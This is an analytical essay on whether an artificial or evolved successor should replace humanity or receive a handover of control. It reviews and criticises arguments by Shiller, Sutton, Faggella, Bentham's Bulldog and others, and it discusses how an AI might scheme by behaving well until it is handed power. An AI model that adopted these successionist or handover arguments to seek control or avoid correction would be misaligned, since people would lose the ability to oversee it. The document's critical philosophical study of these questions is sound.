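# Whether a Successor Intelligence Should Be Preferred to Humanity

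## What a successor could be, and what it means to prefer one

A successor is a kind of intelligent being that would replace humans as the most capable on Earth. Humans might die out and another intelligent species might evolve millions of years later, or humans might build minds that surpass them. Philosophers, AI researchers and, lately, the heads of technology companies disagree about whether giving way to a successor would be good or bad. Some writers think that a successor with richer experience or better morals would have a stronger claim to the future than humans have. Their opponents reply that humans have no duty to give up their place, or that nobody can tell beforehand what the successor would be like.

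### Kinds of successor

An evolved successor is a new intelligent species that evolves naturally after humans go extinct. Suppose a pandemic kills every human and spares most other animals, and thirty million years later the descendants of today's crows or monkeys are smelting metal. Nobody chose them as successors, and they would inherit little from humanity beyond fossils, unusual rock layers and a shortage of easily mined ore.

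An artificial successor consists of minds that humans build and that take humanity's place, such as AI systems that run the world's factories and laboratories and keep running them after the last human has died. These minds would share the Earth with humans for a while and might cause human extinction. Their makers would have shaped them, well or badly, and they would take in some human culture directly, since today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Arguments about artificial successors therefore carry over poorly to evolved ones, and vice versa. If social animals tend to evolve some concern for their fellows, that is a reason for hope about evolved successors such as the crows, but only a weak one about a trained neural network. Similarly, careful training could shape only an artificial successor.

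Descendants are beings that come from humans through evolution, enhancement or the copying of minds, and that keep some continuity of values or memory. The people of a Mars colony might evolve to differ from those on Earth over a few hundred thousand years. A computer might run a detailed copy of a particular person's brain, called an upload. Whether such beings would be humanity surviving or something new depends partly on how one defines humanity. Many people who recoil from an artificial successor find descendants acceptable.

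Humans may not be able to keep up with AI by merging with it, though. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander expects no merger by default, and he cites chess as evidence. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but after that the human added nothing. The comparison is limited, because chess players want to win, while a person might want to be uploaded for other reasons, such as not dying.

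Civilisations from other planets raise a similar question because, like an evolved successor, they would not be products of human biology or human teaching. If such a civilisation would one day settle the region of space that humans might otherwise have settled, how bad human extinction would be depends partly on how good its use of that region would be compared with ours. Unlike an evolved successor, aliens could meet humanity while it still exists, and the two could in principle share the region.

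Whether a successor is preferable depends on the alternative. If humans are already extinct, a planet with an intelligent species of crows may well be better than one with no intelligent species. Someone can believe this and still think human survival would be far better than either. When the successor is artificial, the alternative is usually that humanity continues, which is much harder to improve on.

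### Value, action and authority

People often confuse three questions about a successor: whether a world with it would be better, whether anyone would be right to bring that world about, and who may decide. For example, a happier family might make better use of a house than its current residents, but that wouldn't justify evicting them. Even if there were a good reason to move the residents, a passing stranger would have no authority to order it.

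Alexander separates value from action with a story about an alien fleet heading for Earth. Scientists translate its messages and learn that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thinks almost everyone would say that if humans found a clever trick to defeat the aliens, they should use it, and he grounds this answer in basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace humans by force.

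The story is not a clean test, because a plan to exterminate a planet's inhabitants is also evidence of bad character. A reader may side with the humans because the aliens now seem worse, without thinking about rights at all. Alexander himself says that killers on that scale are less superior than they suppose. A gentler story earlier in his essay isolates value better. AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember their human forebears fondly and make art of their own, while the humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they came to prefer robot partners to each other. No one commits murder, but opinions still divide on whether the resulting world is as good as one with people in it.

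In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks who has the right to decide on replacement and what should happen if living humans refuse. He observes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main routes to replacement are force and trickery. He also denies that the present generation has any moral right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later. Taken literally, that rules out replacement even by a unanimous vote. Yet he allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose some form of handover after reflection. Here he appeals to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

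Kulveit also notes that advocates often defend the modest claim that some succession might someday be desirable, then argue as if they had shown that the succession likely to happen if no one tries to prevent it would be good. Someone could prefer the best artificial successor imaginable without preferring the one that a hurried industry would actually produce.

Questions of action and authority hardly arise in this form for an evolved successor, since no one proposes killing humanity so that another species, such as crows, might replace it. But if another species would probably replace humanity and do well, human extinction would be a smaller loss to the long-run future, and there might be somewhat less reason to make sacrifices now to prevent it.

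### Capability and motivation

Much of what people hope for from the long future needs large-scale technology, such as industry, asteroid deflection or settlement beyond Earth. A successor would need both the capability and the motivation to build it. Capability is what a species can do with its knowledge, tools, foresight and organisation. Motivation is the will to use that capability for large, long projects, and intelligence alone does not guarantee it.

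A definition of control helps distinguish the two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system that carries out the goals needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. And the parts of that system must work toward roughly the same ends.

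If an asteroid large enough to end civilisation were due to arrive in twenty years, stopping it would take both capability and concern for the future. The capability includes telescopes to find the asteroid, people who can work out a response, a spacecraft to push it off course, enough rockets and warning to survive a failed launch, and space agencies that don't undo each other's work. The inhabitants of a Bronze Age city who somehow learned of the asteroid would have had every motive to stop it but no means. A species with excellent telescopes and rocket engineers could deflect it, but would never do so if its members cared about their kin and the coming season and about nothing later.

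That second species shows that Chin and colleagues' definition of control is too broad for this purpose. The definition doesn't require goals to be large, so if the species' members set out each year to feed their young and always succeed, they count as in control of their lives, even though the asteroid still hits.

An artificial successor could fail in the same way for a different reason. An AI might solve very hard problems when asked and otherwise do nothing. Human requests would supply its motivation, so if it replaced humanity, its ability might go unused.

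### Replacement and handover

Replacement means that a successor exists and humanity no longer does. In a handover, humans transfer control over the future to AI and go on living. Either can happen without the other. An evolved successor would replace humanity without anyone having handed over control, and a handover might leave billions of people comfortable for as long as the AI allowed it.

*Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) describes a handover that many people in San Francisco regard as one of the better outcomes. People live on, well looked after, in "a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide". The purest version Teslo discusses comes from a later essay by Alexander. Humans would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it shared their values and tried to do what they wanted. They would then ask it to arrange the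 world as it saw fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned. She also cannot see where the consent of most of humanity would come in, so the question of who has the authority to hand over control remains even if nobody dies.

Handing over a task is a much smaller step than handing over the future. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering but still picks the destination. According to Chin and colleagues, control exists at several levels, and losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. In a full handover, people give up the highest level, the setting of goals. This is especially grave if it leads to lock-in, a state in which the values that govern the future can no longer be changed. People who have given an AI command of every army and power station may be unable to take it back, as a government could if it had only let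 an AI run the tax office for a year.

### Moral patients and good successors

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. A good successor is one whose control of the future people could endorse on reflection. A cruel dictator feels pain, and torturing him would be wrong, but that does not mean he should govern. Similarly, AI systems might turn out to be conscious and deserve protection without being fit to inherit the world.

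Alexander describes what would make an artificial successor good or bad. His bad case is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no inner life and studies physics only to make more paperclips. It is an extreme example of unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not try to do what its makers want. He hopes instead for a successor that is conscious, consists of separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and takes an interest in art, science and philosophy. He thinks none of these traits is guaranteed, since consciousness might arise from only a few of the possible ways of processing information, and music may be an accident of how human brains are built.

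His alien fleet would have most of these qualities. The aliens are moral patients by any ordinary standard, but they would be very poor successors because they plan to kill everyone on Earth. Kulveit thinks advocates of replacement exploit the difference between being a moral patient and being a good successor by borrowing the moral force of campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, so that defending humanity looks like bigotry against digital minds. Whatever the merits of that charge, a being can deserve decent treatment without having a claim to rule.

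### A short history of the debate

The idea of machines as humanity's heirs predates the AI systems that now make it seem urgent. The title of roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* refers to his view of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth and that they would be our children.

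The best-known quarrel on the subject was between Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk testified on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk gave the insult as the reason OpenAI exists. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived.

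Musk was a party to the case and had an interest in how the court understood OpenAI's origins. The date of the quarrel is also uncertain, since Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. The substance of Musk's account has some support. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays a *Wall Street Journal* essay that draws on *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark. In the book, Page argues passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that people should let the best minds win. This is close to what Musk describes, but it doesn't go as far as the remark about extinction.

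The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name successionism to the view that AI should take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) helped the word reach general readers.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, thinks the label "AI successionism" does harm. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres argues that it draws attention to people who want newly built AI to displace humanity, and away from a larger group who want to displace it themselves after enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres expects the two groups to fight in public over which replacement is best, leaving readers with the false impression that only the first group wants humanity replaced.

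Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans (people changed so far that they form a new species) live alongside ordinary humans, from a "replacement view", on which ordinary humans disappear. The objection depends on the claim that coexistence would not last, because once posthumans ran everything, they would have little reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and still consume resources.

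The distinction between descendants and newly built minds is real, and the word "successionism" obscures it. The charge about motives is weaker. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI on merging with machines and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on digital human minds, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Someone who wants to become posthuman and wrongly expects ordinary humans to be safe is reckless, but does not want them gone. Whether posthumans would discard people they did not need depends on what posthumans valued.

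By November 2026 the public argument had moved to handover. Teslo's essay appeared on the 11th. On the 25th, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some of Anthropic's employees expected humans to pass authority to superintelligent AI, and thought that in many cases they should. Amodei rejected the report the same day. He complained that it blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole job, such as designing a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). In December, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) replied that it was still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover.

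Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The only plan he knew of that avoided handover without being at least as bad was not to build superintelligent AI.

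## Arguments that a better successor should take humanity's place

Some writers think humanity ought to give way to a better successor even if it could keep its place. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended this view premise by premise in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument covers only artificial successors, because it depends on humans being able to choose what the successor will be like.

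### Shiller's premises

He starts from two assumptions about technology. The first is that humans will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, happiness, friendship and creativity. He calls consciousness the most controversial part and does not claim to settle it, but he sketches an argument in a footnote. Engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do. If neurons control everything people do, and artificial parts can do the same work, the right arrangement of those parts would behave like a person. People already credit other animals with experiences when similar processes lead them to behave in similar ways, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to machines.

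The second assumption is that the makers could leave out human vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped human ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So people age, want things they cannot have, give in to temptations they later regret, and are cruel to outsiders. The makers would not have to copy these traits.

The moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. Suppose a government keeps burning coal for a century when it could have built nuclear plants. The choice changes where people work, whom they meet and which children they have. The people who later suffer the heatwaves would never have existed under the other policy,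 so if their lives are worth living, the coal has not left any of them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong.

Shiller puts that judgement into a second principle, Future Nonmaleficence, under which people should not improve their own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if the choice changes who will exist. He expects readers to accept this principle and argues that, if they do, they cannot reject the first.

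A critic might say that doing harm is worse than failing to help. A defender of replacement thinks this distinction is suspect in general and gets its appeal from the distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it, which is not part of either the principle against harming or the principle of helping. The critic might instead say that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but not wrong to fail to raise it. But choices about the far future replace one set of people with another, so they don't lower any particular person's well-being. A ban on lowering well-being would therefore have to mean a ban on choosing the future with less of it, which commits anyone who accepts the ban to choosing the future with more.

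He also argues that benefits to future people must carry some weight, because almost any large policy does some harm in the long run. A new railway, for example, will eventually cause a few deaths that would not otherwise have happened. If only harms counted, nobody could ever justify building one.

One argument for replacement starts from the claim that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives. Artificial creatures could come closer while using less land, energy and raw material. Since resources are finite, on this argument humans should bring about their own extinction once such creatures are possible, so that the resources go where they do more good. The reasoning resembles the ethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If that child would be artificial, the same principle would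 favor having it. Replacement would matter more than any single choice of this kind, because every later generation would also benefit.

He holds that nobody may force the change on people who do not want it, and that nobody has to commit suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. Anyone who wanted a biological child could have one, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do, but does not say that refusing would be wrong.

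These limits make the proposal gentler but much harder to carry out. If anyone may have children, a few thousand families who want them can keep the species going. Extinction would therefore need nearly unanimous consent over many generations, and no one could ensure that without breaking the limits.

### Where the argument is weak

The derivation does not fully support its conclusion. The railway argument shows that benefits count for something, but someone who weighs harms three times as heavily as benefits can still approve of the railway. The coal policy may also be wrong for a different reason, which is that each generation owes the next a decent standard of life and the coal leaves people hungry or flooded out of their homes. Someone who believes this can condemn the policy and still see no duty to replace humans who live decently with beings who live superbly. Shiller treats the denial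 of strong duties to future generations as an extreme view with few adherents, but this version of it is moderate.

His principle also applies only when living people would lose comparatively little, and they might lose a great deal if humanity ended. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A woman knows that she will live a full life, but that a catastrophe will destroy all human life thirty days after her death. Scheffler thinks many of her projects would lose their value, even if nothing in her own experience changed. Looking for a cure for cancer, for example, would lose its value because nobody would be left to need the cure.

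Danaher thinks that artificial offspring could fill this gap if they shared enough of people's values and interests. They would also be hardier than humans, and so more likely to survive. Having such successors would help with some projects more than others. A novelist among the last humans might hope that robots would read her books, but the cancer researcher would have no patients, since Danaher wants the offspring to be free of human diseases. His argument is about what gives meaning to people's lives now. It gives them a reason to make artificial offspring, but they could do that while still having ordinary children.

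Shiller replies to three objections. One is that imperfection makes life better, because overcoming obstacles is part of what gives it meaning. He grants this but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. If artificial creatures need obstacles, their makers can supply them, including gambling problems and failed romances. This reply requires his first assumption to be true. It also requires the makers to know how long a good life lasts and how much disappointment it should contain, which the power to install any trait would not tell them.

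Another objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. He answers that human bodies are hard to repair, that genes interact with the environment in complicated ways, and that AI was advancing faster than psychology. AI has since advanced very fast, but this also strengthens the objection, because AI that can do medical research makes it easier to improve humans. His second answer is that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space, so artificial creatures would still need fewer resources. But if lives that are better or need fewer resources always have the stronger claim to them, the artificial successors should also give way to a more efficient model, and that model to the next, which he may not want to accept.

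The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that designers could produce far more variety with the same resources, and that an artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature. The first reply is hard to reconcile with Danaher's point, because the stranger the successors are, the less they can carry on what the last humans cared about.

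He then adds that a token number of humans could survive in small communities if a species is worth preserving for its own sake. This concedes most of the case for extinction. It leaves an argument for having fewer humans and many more artificial beings, which depends on the two competing for the same resources. He accepts that some readers will take his paper as a reason to reject one of its premises, but he attributes much of their reluctance to bias in favour of their own species. That charge depends on whether partiality towards one's own kind is always a bias.

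### The argument from cosmic evolution

Other advocates argue more from the history of the universe than from the welfare of future beings. They say that matter formed stars and planets, planets gave rise to life, life produced humans, and humans are now producing something greater. Hans Moravec held a similar view in the 1980s. Vox, as quoted by Torres, says successionists see AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution".

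Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, argues this way. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession by AI, or by humans enhanced with AI, is inevitable for four reasons: humanity has no single government or agreed view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

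The last two steps are less certain than he suggests. Governments that disagree about almost everything else can still agree to restrict a technology, so the absence of a world government does not guarantee that research will continue until it produces superintelligence. Intelligence is also only one source of power. The most intelligent people in a country seldom run it, though a much larger gap in intelligence, like that between humans and chimpanzees, may be enough to give the smarter side control.

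Even if all four steps are correct, they don't establish whether succession would be good, and Sutton agrees that some of the possible outcomes are bad. He welcomes succession based on what he calls the point of view of the universe, in which he counts four great stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings. Animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, just as people can have children without knowing how a child's mind works. He says that the makers of designed minds understand them and can therefore change them, and that those minds will design others. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton concluded that people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also claimed that making intelligent machines is part of humans' role in the universe, according to BetaKit's *Richard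 Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

Sutton's contrast between replication and design does not fit today's AI very well. Developers choose a network's structure and training, but they do not write its behaviour line by line, and they can explain only a small part of what happens inside it. In that respect they are more like the parents in his contrast than the designers.

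A larger problem is that "next" can mean either "later" or "better". If it only means "later", it gives nobody a reason to want what comes next. The brightening Sun will one day make the Earth too hot for life, but no one has a duty to hasten that. If "next" means "better", the advocate needs a standard of what is better, and the argument would depend on that standard whether or not the universe had a direction. Sutton partly conceded this when he told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If that is a choice, the history of the universe does not settle which attitude is right.

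Patel pressed Sutton on the same point. Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis because they were family. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. Patel replied that even a Russian who was tired of the tsar would have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton then said that any change should be voluntary, which is a serious restriction on a process he considers inevitable.

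If succession is inevitable, effort spent on preventing it would do more good if it went into shaping the successor. That is a reason to be careful about what the successor is like, but not a reason to prefer it to humanity, and it applies equally to people who dread the outcome.

A popular image for the same idea is the bootloader, a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). The remark is striking because Musk says he fell out with Larry Page over the same subject. Teslo found the image again in an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". A bootloader has a purpose because a programmer gave it one, but evolution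 gave humans no such purpose, so people who use the image are assuming a designer they do not believe in.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a more demanding standard. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He has held symposiums on the idea and runs an interview series about it, The Trajectory. One of his guests, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, suggested instead that the worthy successor might be a whole civilisation that had grown wiser, with AI as one of the tools that helped it.

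Faggella's claim is hard to dispute as a conditional, since anyone who would gladly prefer a successor does prefer it. It is harder to say what would make a successor worthy. Faggella's own measure is "potentia", which David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean roughly the spark of life. Broad measures like this tend to give wrong answers in extreme cases. If complexity were the measure of value, for example, a string of random digits would be as valuable as anything can be, on one standard definition of complexity.

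Shapiro says he used to believe in replacement. He still thinks machines will surpass humans at nearly everything, because no law of physics makes the human brain the best possible one, but he denies that this gives them a right to take over. For Faggella to be right, he argues, humanity would have to be inferior, unworthy and beyond redemption, and nobody has the authority to pass that judgement. This overstates what Faggella has to show, which is only that the successor would be better. But Shapiro is right that being better than humans does not by itself entitle a successor to replace them.

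### Whether a successor would have experiences

Shiller's argument and the cosmic argument would both lose most of their force if the successor felt nothing, because they appeal to welfare, and machines with no inner life would have no joy or suffering. Shiller calls it very reasonable to think that humans might never know whether they had made a conscious machine. But he warns that critics who rely only on this doubt will have no answer if scientists remove it.

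In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) argue that an unconscious successor would still be worth having in one situation, when something like runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses is slowly killing everyone. They regard human extinction as a great loss and would prevent it if they could. As insurance, humanity could build humanoid robots that would each learn a particular person's voice, habits, tastes and memories. Lavazza and Vilaça borrow the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot called Klara imitate her dying daughter. A machine-learning system would choose whom to copy and which traits to keep, because governments would never agree.

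They accept that such robots would probably not be conscious, and that conscious beings are the main source of value in the universe. But they think the robots would still save part of what humans had created. The robots could preserve knowledge, add to it, and treat each other well. They might even restart life from simple chemicals one day and guide its evolution towards beings like humans, which would restore all the lost value.

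Restarting life is the most convincing of these, but a well-stocked automated laboratory could do it without a society of imitation people. The point about kindness is much weaker. In the novel, Klara gives up a component she needs for the sake of a sick girl, and her sacrifice matters because the girl can suffer and recover. If no robot can feel anything, robots' kindness to each other doesn't prevent any pain. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the robots would have a new kind of value, somewhere between that of a tool and that of a person, but they say little about where it would come from.

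The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied to them in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). He thinks few people would accept extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they mastered the piano or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. This case may mislead, because people who imagine it are grieving for their own lost experience. His other case avoids that problem by imagining a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which keep advancing chess, science and the arts with nobody there to notice. He doubts that such a world has much value.

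Erler considers one way the robots might be more than substitutes. On a well-known theory, a person survives as long as enough memories, beliefs and desires carry over from one time to the next. If a system can have memories and desires without feeling anything, people could in principle survive human extinction as unconscious machines. Surviving this way might even be good for them, if knowledge and achievement are good whether or not anyone experiences them. Erler finds these assumptions unpersuasive, and concludes that the case for insurance against extinction would be much stronger if the successors were conscious. He also worries that the plan would divert effort from preventing extinction.

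His doubts show that a successor would provide only a little value as insurance, which may be enough if creating it takes few resources and the alternative is nothing. But the argument assumes that humans are already doomed, so it doesn't support replacing a humanity that could survive.

It is hard to tell whether a machine is conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test, devised by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, that examines whether a machine thinks of itself as more than its physical parts and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies. They point out that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. A model trained on thousands of years of human writing about souls and reincarnation can discuss them fluently whether or not it feels anything. Failing the test would also be weak evidence, because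 developers can train a model to deny having experiences.

Shiller's footnote relies on similar behaviour that comes from similar processes, as in other mammals, so it doesn't help much with language models. They may talk like people, but they learned to do so by predicting text, and their artificial neurons are only loosely like the brain's. A detailed copy of a human brain would fit his argument better. But Lavazza and Vilaça note that nobody is close to building one, and that even for such a copy, the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness rests on strong assumptions.

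The argument for replacement depends heavily on whether the successors would be conscious. Let *p* be the probability that they would be, and *r* be how many times better their world would be than a human one if they were. If a world without consciousness is worth nothing, replacement has the higher expected value only when *p* × *r* is greater than 1. With a one-in-five chance of consciousness, the successors' world would have to be more than five times as good. An advocate can reply that *r* might be in the billions, given how many digital minds a galaxy could hold. But then even a one-in-a-million chance of consciousness would justify replacing humanity, and the decision would rest almost entirely on a guess about *r*. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until *p* is better known.

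### Handing decisions to reflective AI

The most developed recent argument is for handing decisions over to AIs rather than replacing humanity. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that AIs should eventually make nearly all high-stakes decisions. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, identifies him as the blogger Matthew Adelstein. He wants AIs that think hard about ethics and change their minds, and he finds the prospect of AIs preserving today's human values for ever frightening. In a footnote he sides with Faggella's idea of a worthy successor, though his own plan lets humanity survive.

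His first reason is virtue. No moral aim guided human evolution, but developers build AIs with moral aims in mind, so he sees no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate an AI could be. He says that current models are already kinder and more reflective than people. That is weak evidence for how an AI would behave in charge of the world, because a chatbot gives up nothing by being polite and people can switch it off.

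The second reason is intelligence. Future decisions may include how to share out the resources of space and how to stop small groups from destroying whole civilisations. He argues against a human veto by comparing it to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would make Carlsen play worse. But Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, while political disputes are often about what to aim for, and being cleverer does not give anyone the right to settle that for others.

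His third reason is that AI may create crises faster than any human can respond to them. But people could hand over urgent tasks, such as shutting down a failing reactor, and still choose the goals themselves. They might also slow the AI development that would cause the rush.

This argument rests on his estimate of what is at stake. He compares three futures: one that follows the correct moral theory, one that follows a fair compromise between reasonable theories, and one that continues much as the world does now. He guesses that the second has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. The third future, which he expects if humans stay in charge, would therefore achieve less than one per cent of what is possible. One reason for these large differences is that moral theories disagree sharply about the ideal population. If the best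 future is the one with the most total happiness, it might consist of enormous numbers of barely happy people, and that future would be actively bad according to some rival theories.

These figures are guesses, but many people would accept the weaker claim that humans could overlook an enormous wrong. Past societies defended slavery and torture, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks the suffering of wild animals and digital minds may be today's equivalents. The argument still requires some assurance that AIs would see such wrongs more clearly. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he grants that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified and that AI's success at philosophy is likely but not guaranteed.

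He would not hand over power yet. He would first require the AIs to be aligned, good at philosophy, opposed to lock-in, coherent, highly intelligent and well tested.

To establish alignment, he wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from consistently good behaviour when they could misbehave or from tools that can read their motives. But an AI that expects to receive power later has every reason to behave well until then. This also undermines his remark that in 500 years people will either know they have solved alignment or be dead, since they might be alive because the AI was still waiting.

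He suggests testing philosophical ability with benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers, and he expects a good AI philosopher to hold some views that no human holds. But philosophers cannot easily tell whether a strange new moral view is a discovery or a mistake. He also proposes asking the AI itself whether there are objective moral truths, which assumes people can already trust its philosophy.

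The conditions on coherence and lock-in are in tension, because the AIs should have stable preferences but also revise them for good reasons. Somebody has to judge which reasons are good. He would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process that lets humans take back control. But he also says that handover means giving AIs control over the legal system, so the process would work only if the AIs chose to honour it. In this respect handover differs from electing representatives, to which he compares it, because voters can remove representatives without their permission.

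The demand for intelligence is the most serious problem. He would transfer most decisions only after the AIs showed immense superiority, but the further ahead they are, the less able humans are to check whether they meet the other five conditions. Testing helps somewhat, because an AI would only advise for a period and could run a company before it ran a country. But a company is subject to courts and regulators, so a good record there is weak evidence of how the AI would act with nobody above it.

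He adds a safeguard against companies or governments that build AIs to serve their own interests. Leading models from several developers would have to agree on a plan before it went ahead. That would catch a bias found in only one company's models, but models trained by similar methods on similar text may share the same mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that giving digital minds political rights would bring about handover within the liberal tradition, because they would soon outnumber humans. He thinks the only way to prevent this would be to deny them a voice, but limiting how many copies anyone may make could also prevent it. Some such limit seems necessary anyway, since otherwise whoever owned the most computers could create a voting majority. The argument also assumes that the digital minds are conscious, so the uncertainty about *p* applies to it too.

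His most conciliatory idea is that humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while reflective AIs directed what happened in the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about the Earth than about distant galaxies, so he thinks both sides could get nearly everything they want. This is a good reply to Shiller, who wanted humans to free up resources for better lives. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, so the successors would lose almost nothing by leaving one to humans.

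Bentham's Bulldog admits that under this division humans could go on committing serious wrongs in their own region, and that many people would be horrified if AIs filled the rest of space with lives barely worth living. He says less about who would enforce the agreement. Within a few thousand years the AIs would be vastly more powerful than the humans living around one star. If the AIs ever concluded on moral reflection that the solar system could be put to better use, only their willingness to keep the agreement would protect the people in it.

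## Arguments for keeping humanity even if a successor were better

Some arguments against replacing humanity would still apply even if everyone knew that the successors would be conscious, kind and happier than humans. The strength of these arguments depends on how humanity would end. A massacre and a five-hundred-year decline in births could leave the same successor in humanity's place, but some objections apply only to the massacre.

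### Going extinct and being extinct

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. Further-loss views add that the absence of humans would itself be a loss, perhaps a far greater one than the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

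Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone on Earth to stop having children. Humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist, who judges extinction only by how it comes about, has no objection to this. A further-loss theorist, who also counts what is lost once humanity is gone, may still think it a tragedy. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

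Torres sets aside successors that have moral value. If the successor is a good one, many of the supposed further losses from human extinction disappear. Some writers count as a loss the 10^58 or more digital people who might otherwise live across the universe, but a successor could create them. It could also finish the scientific theories that humans left incomplete. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought human extinction would be terrible because only humans can take moral responsibility for what they do, but a good successor could do that too. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include an AI that had killed every human, so by that definition humanity would not be extinct. An argument for keeping humans therefore has to identify either a wrong done to people while they are being replaced or a loss that no successor could make up for.

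### What living people may refuse

Living people have a claim against being killed, sterilised, or overruled on whether their families and communities continue. More happiness for others doesn't cancel such claims, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. Forced replacement would violate at least one of these claims, so it would be wrong however happy the successors were.

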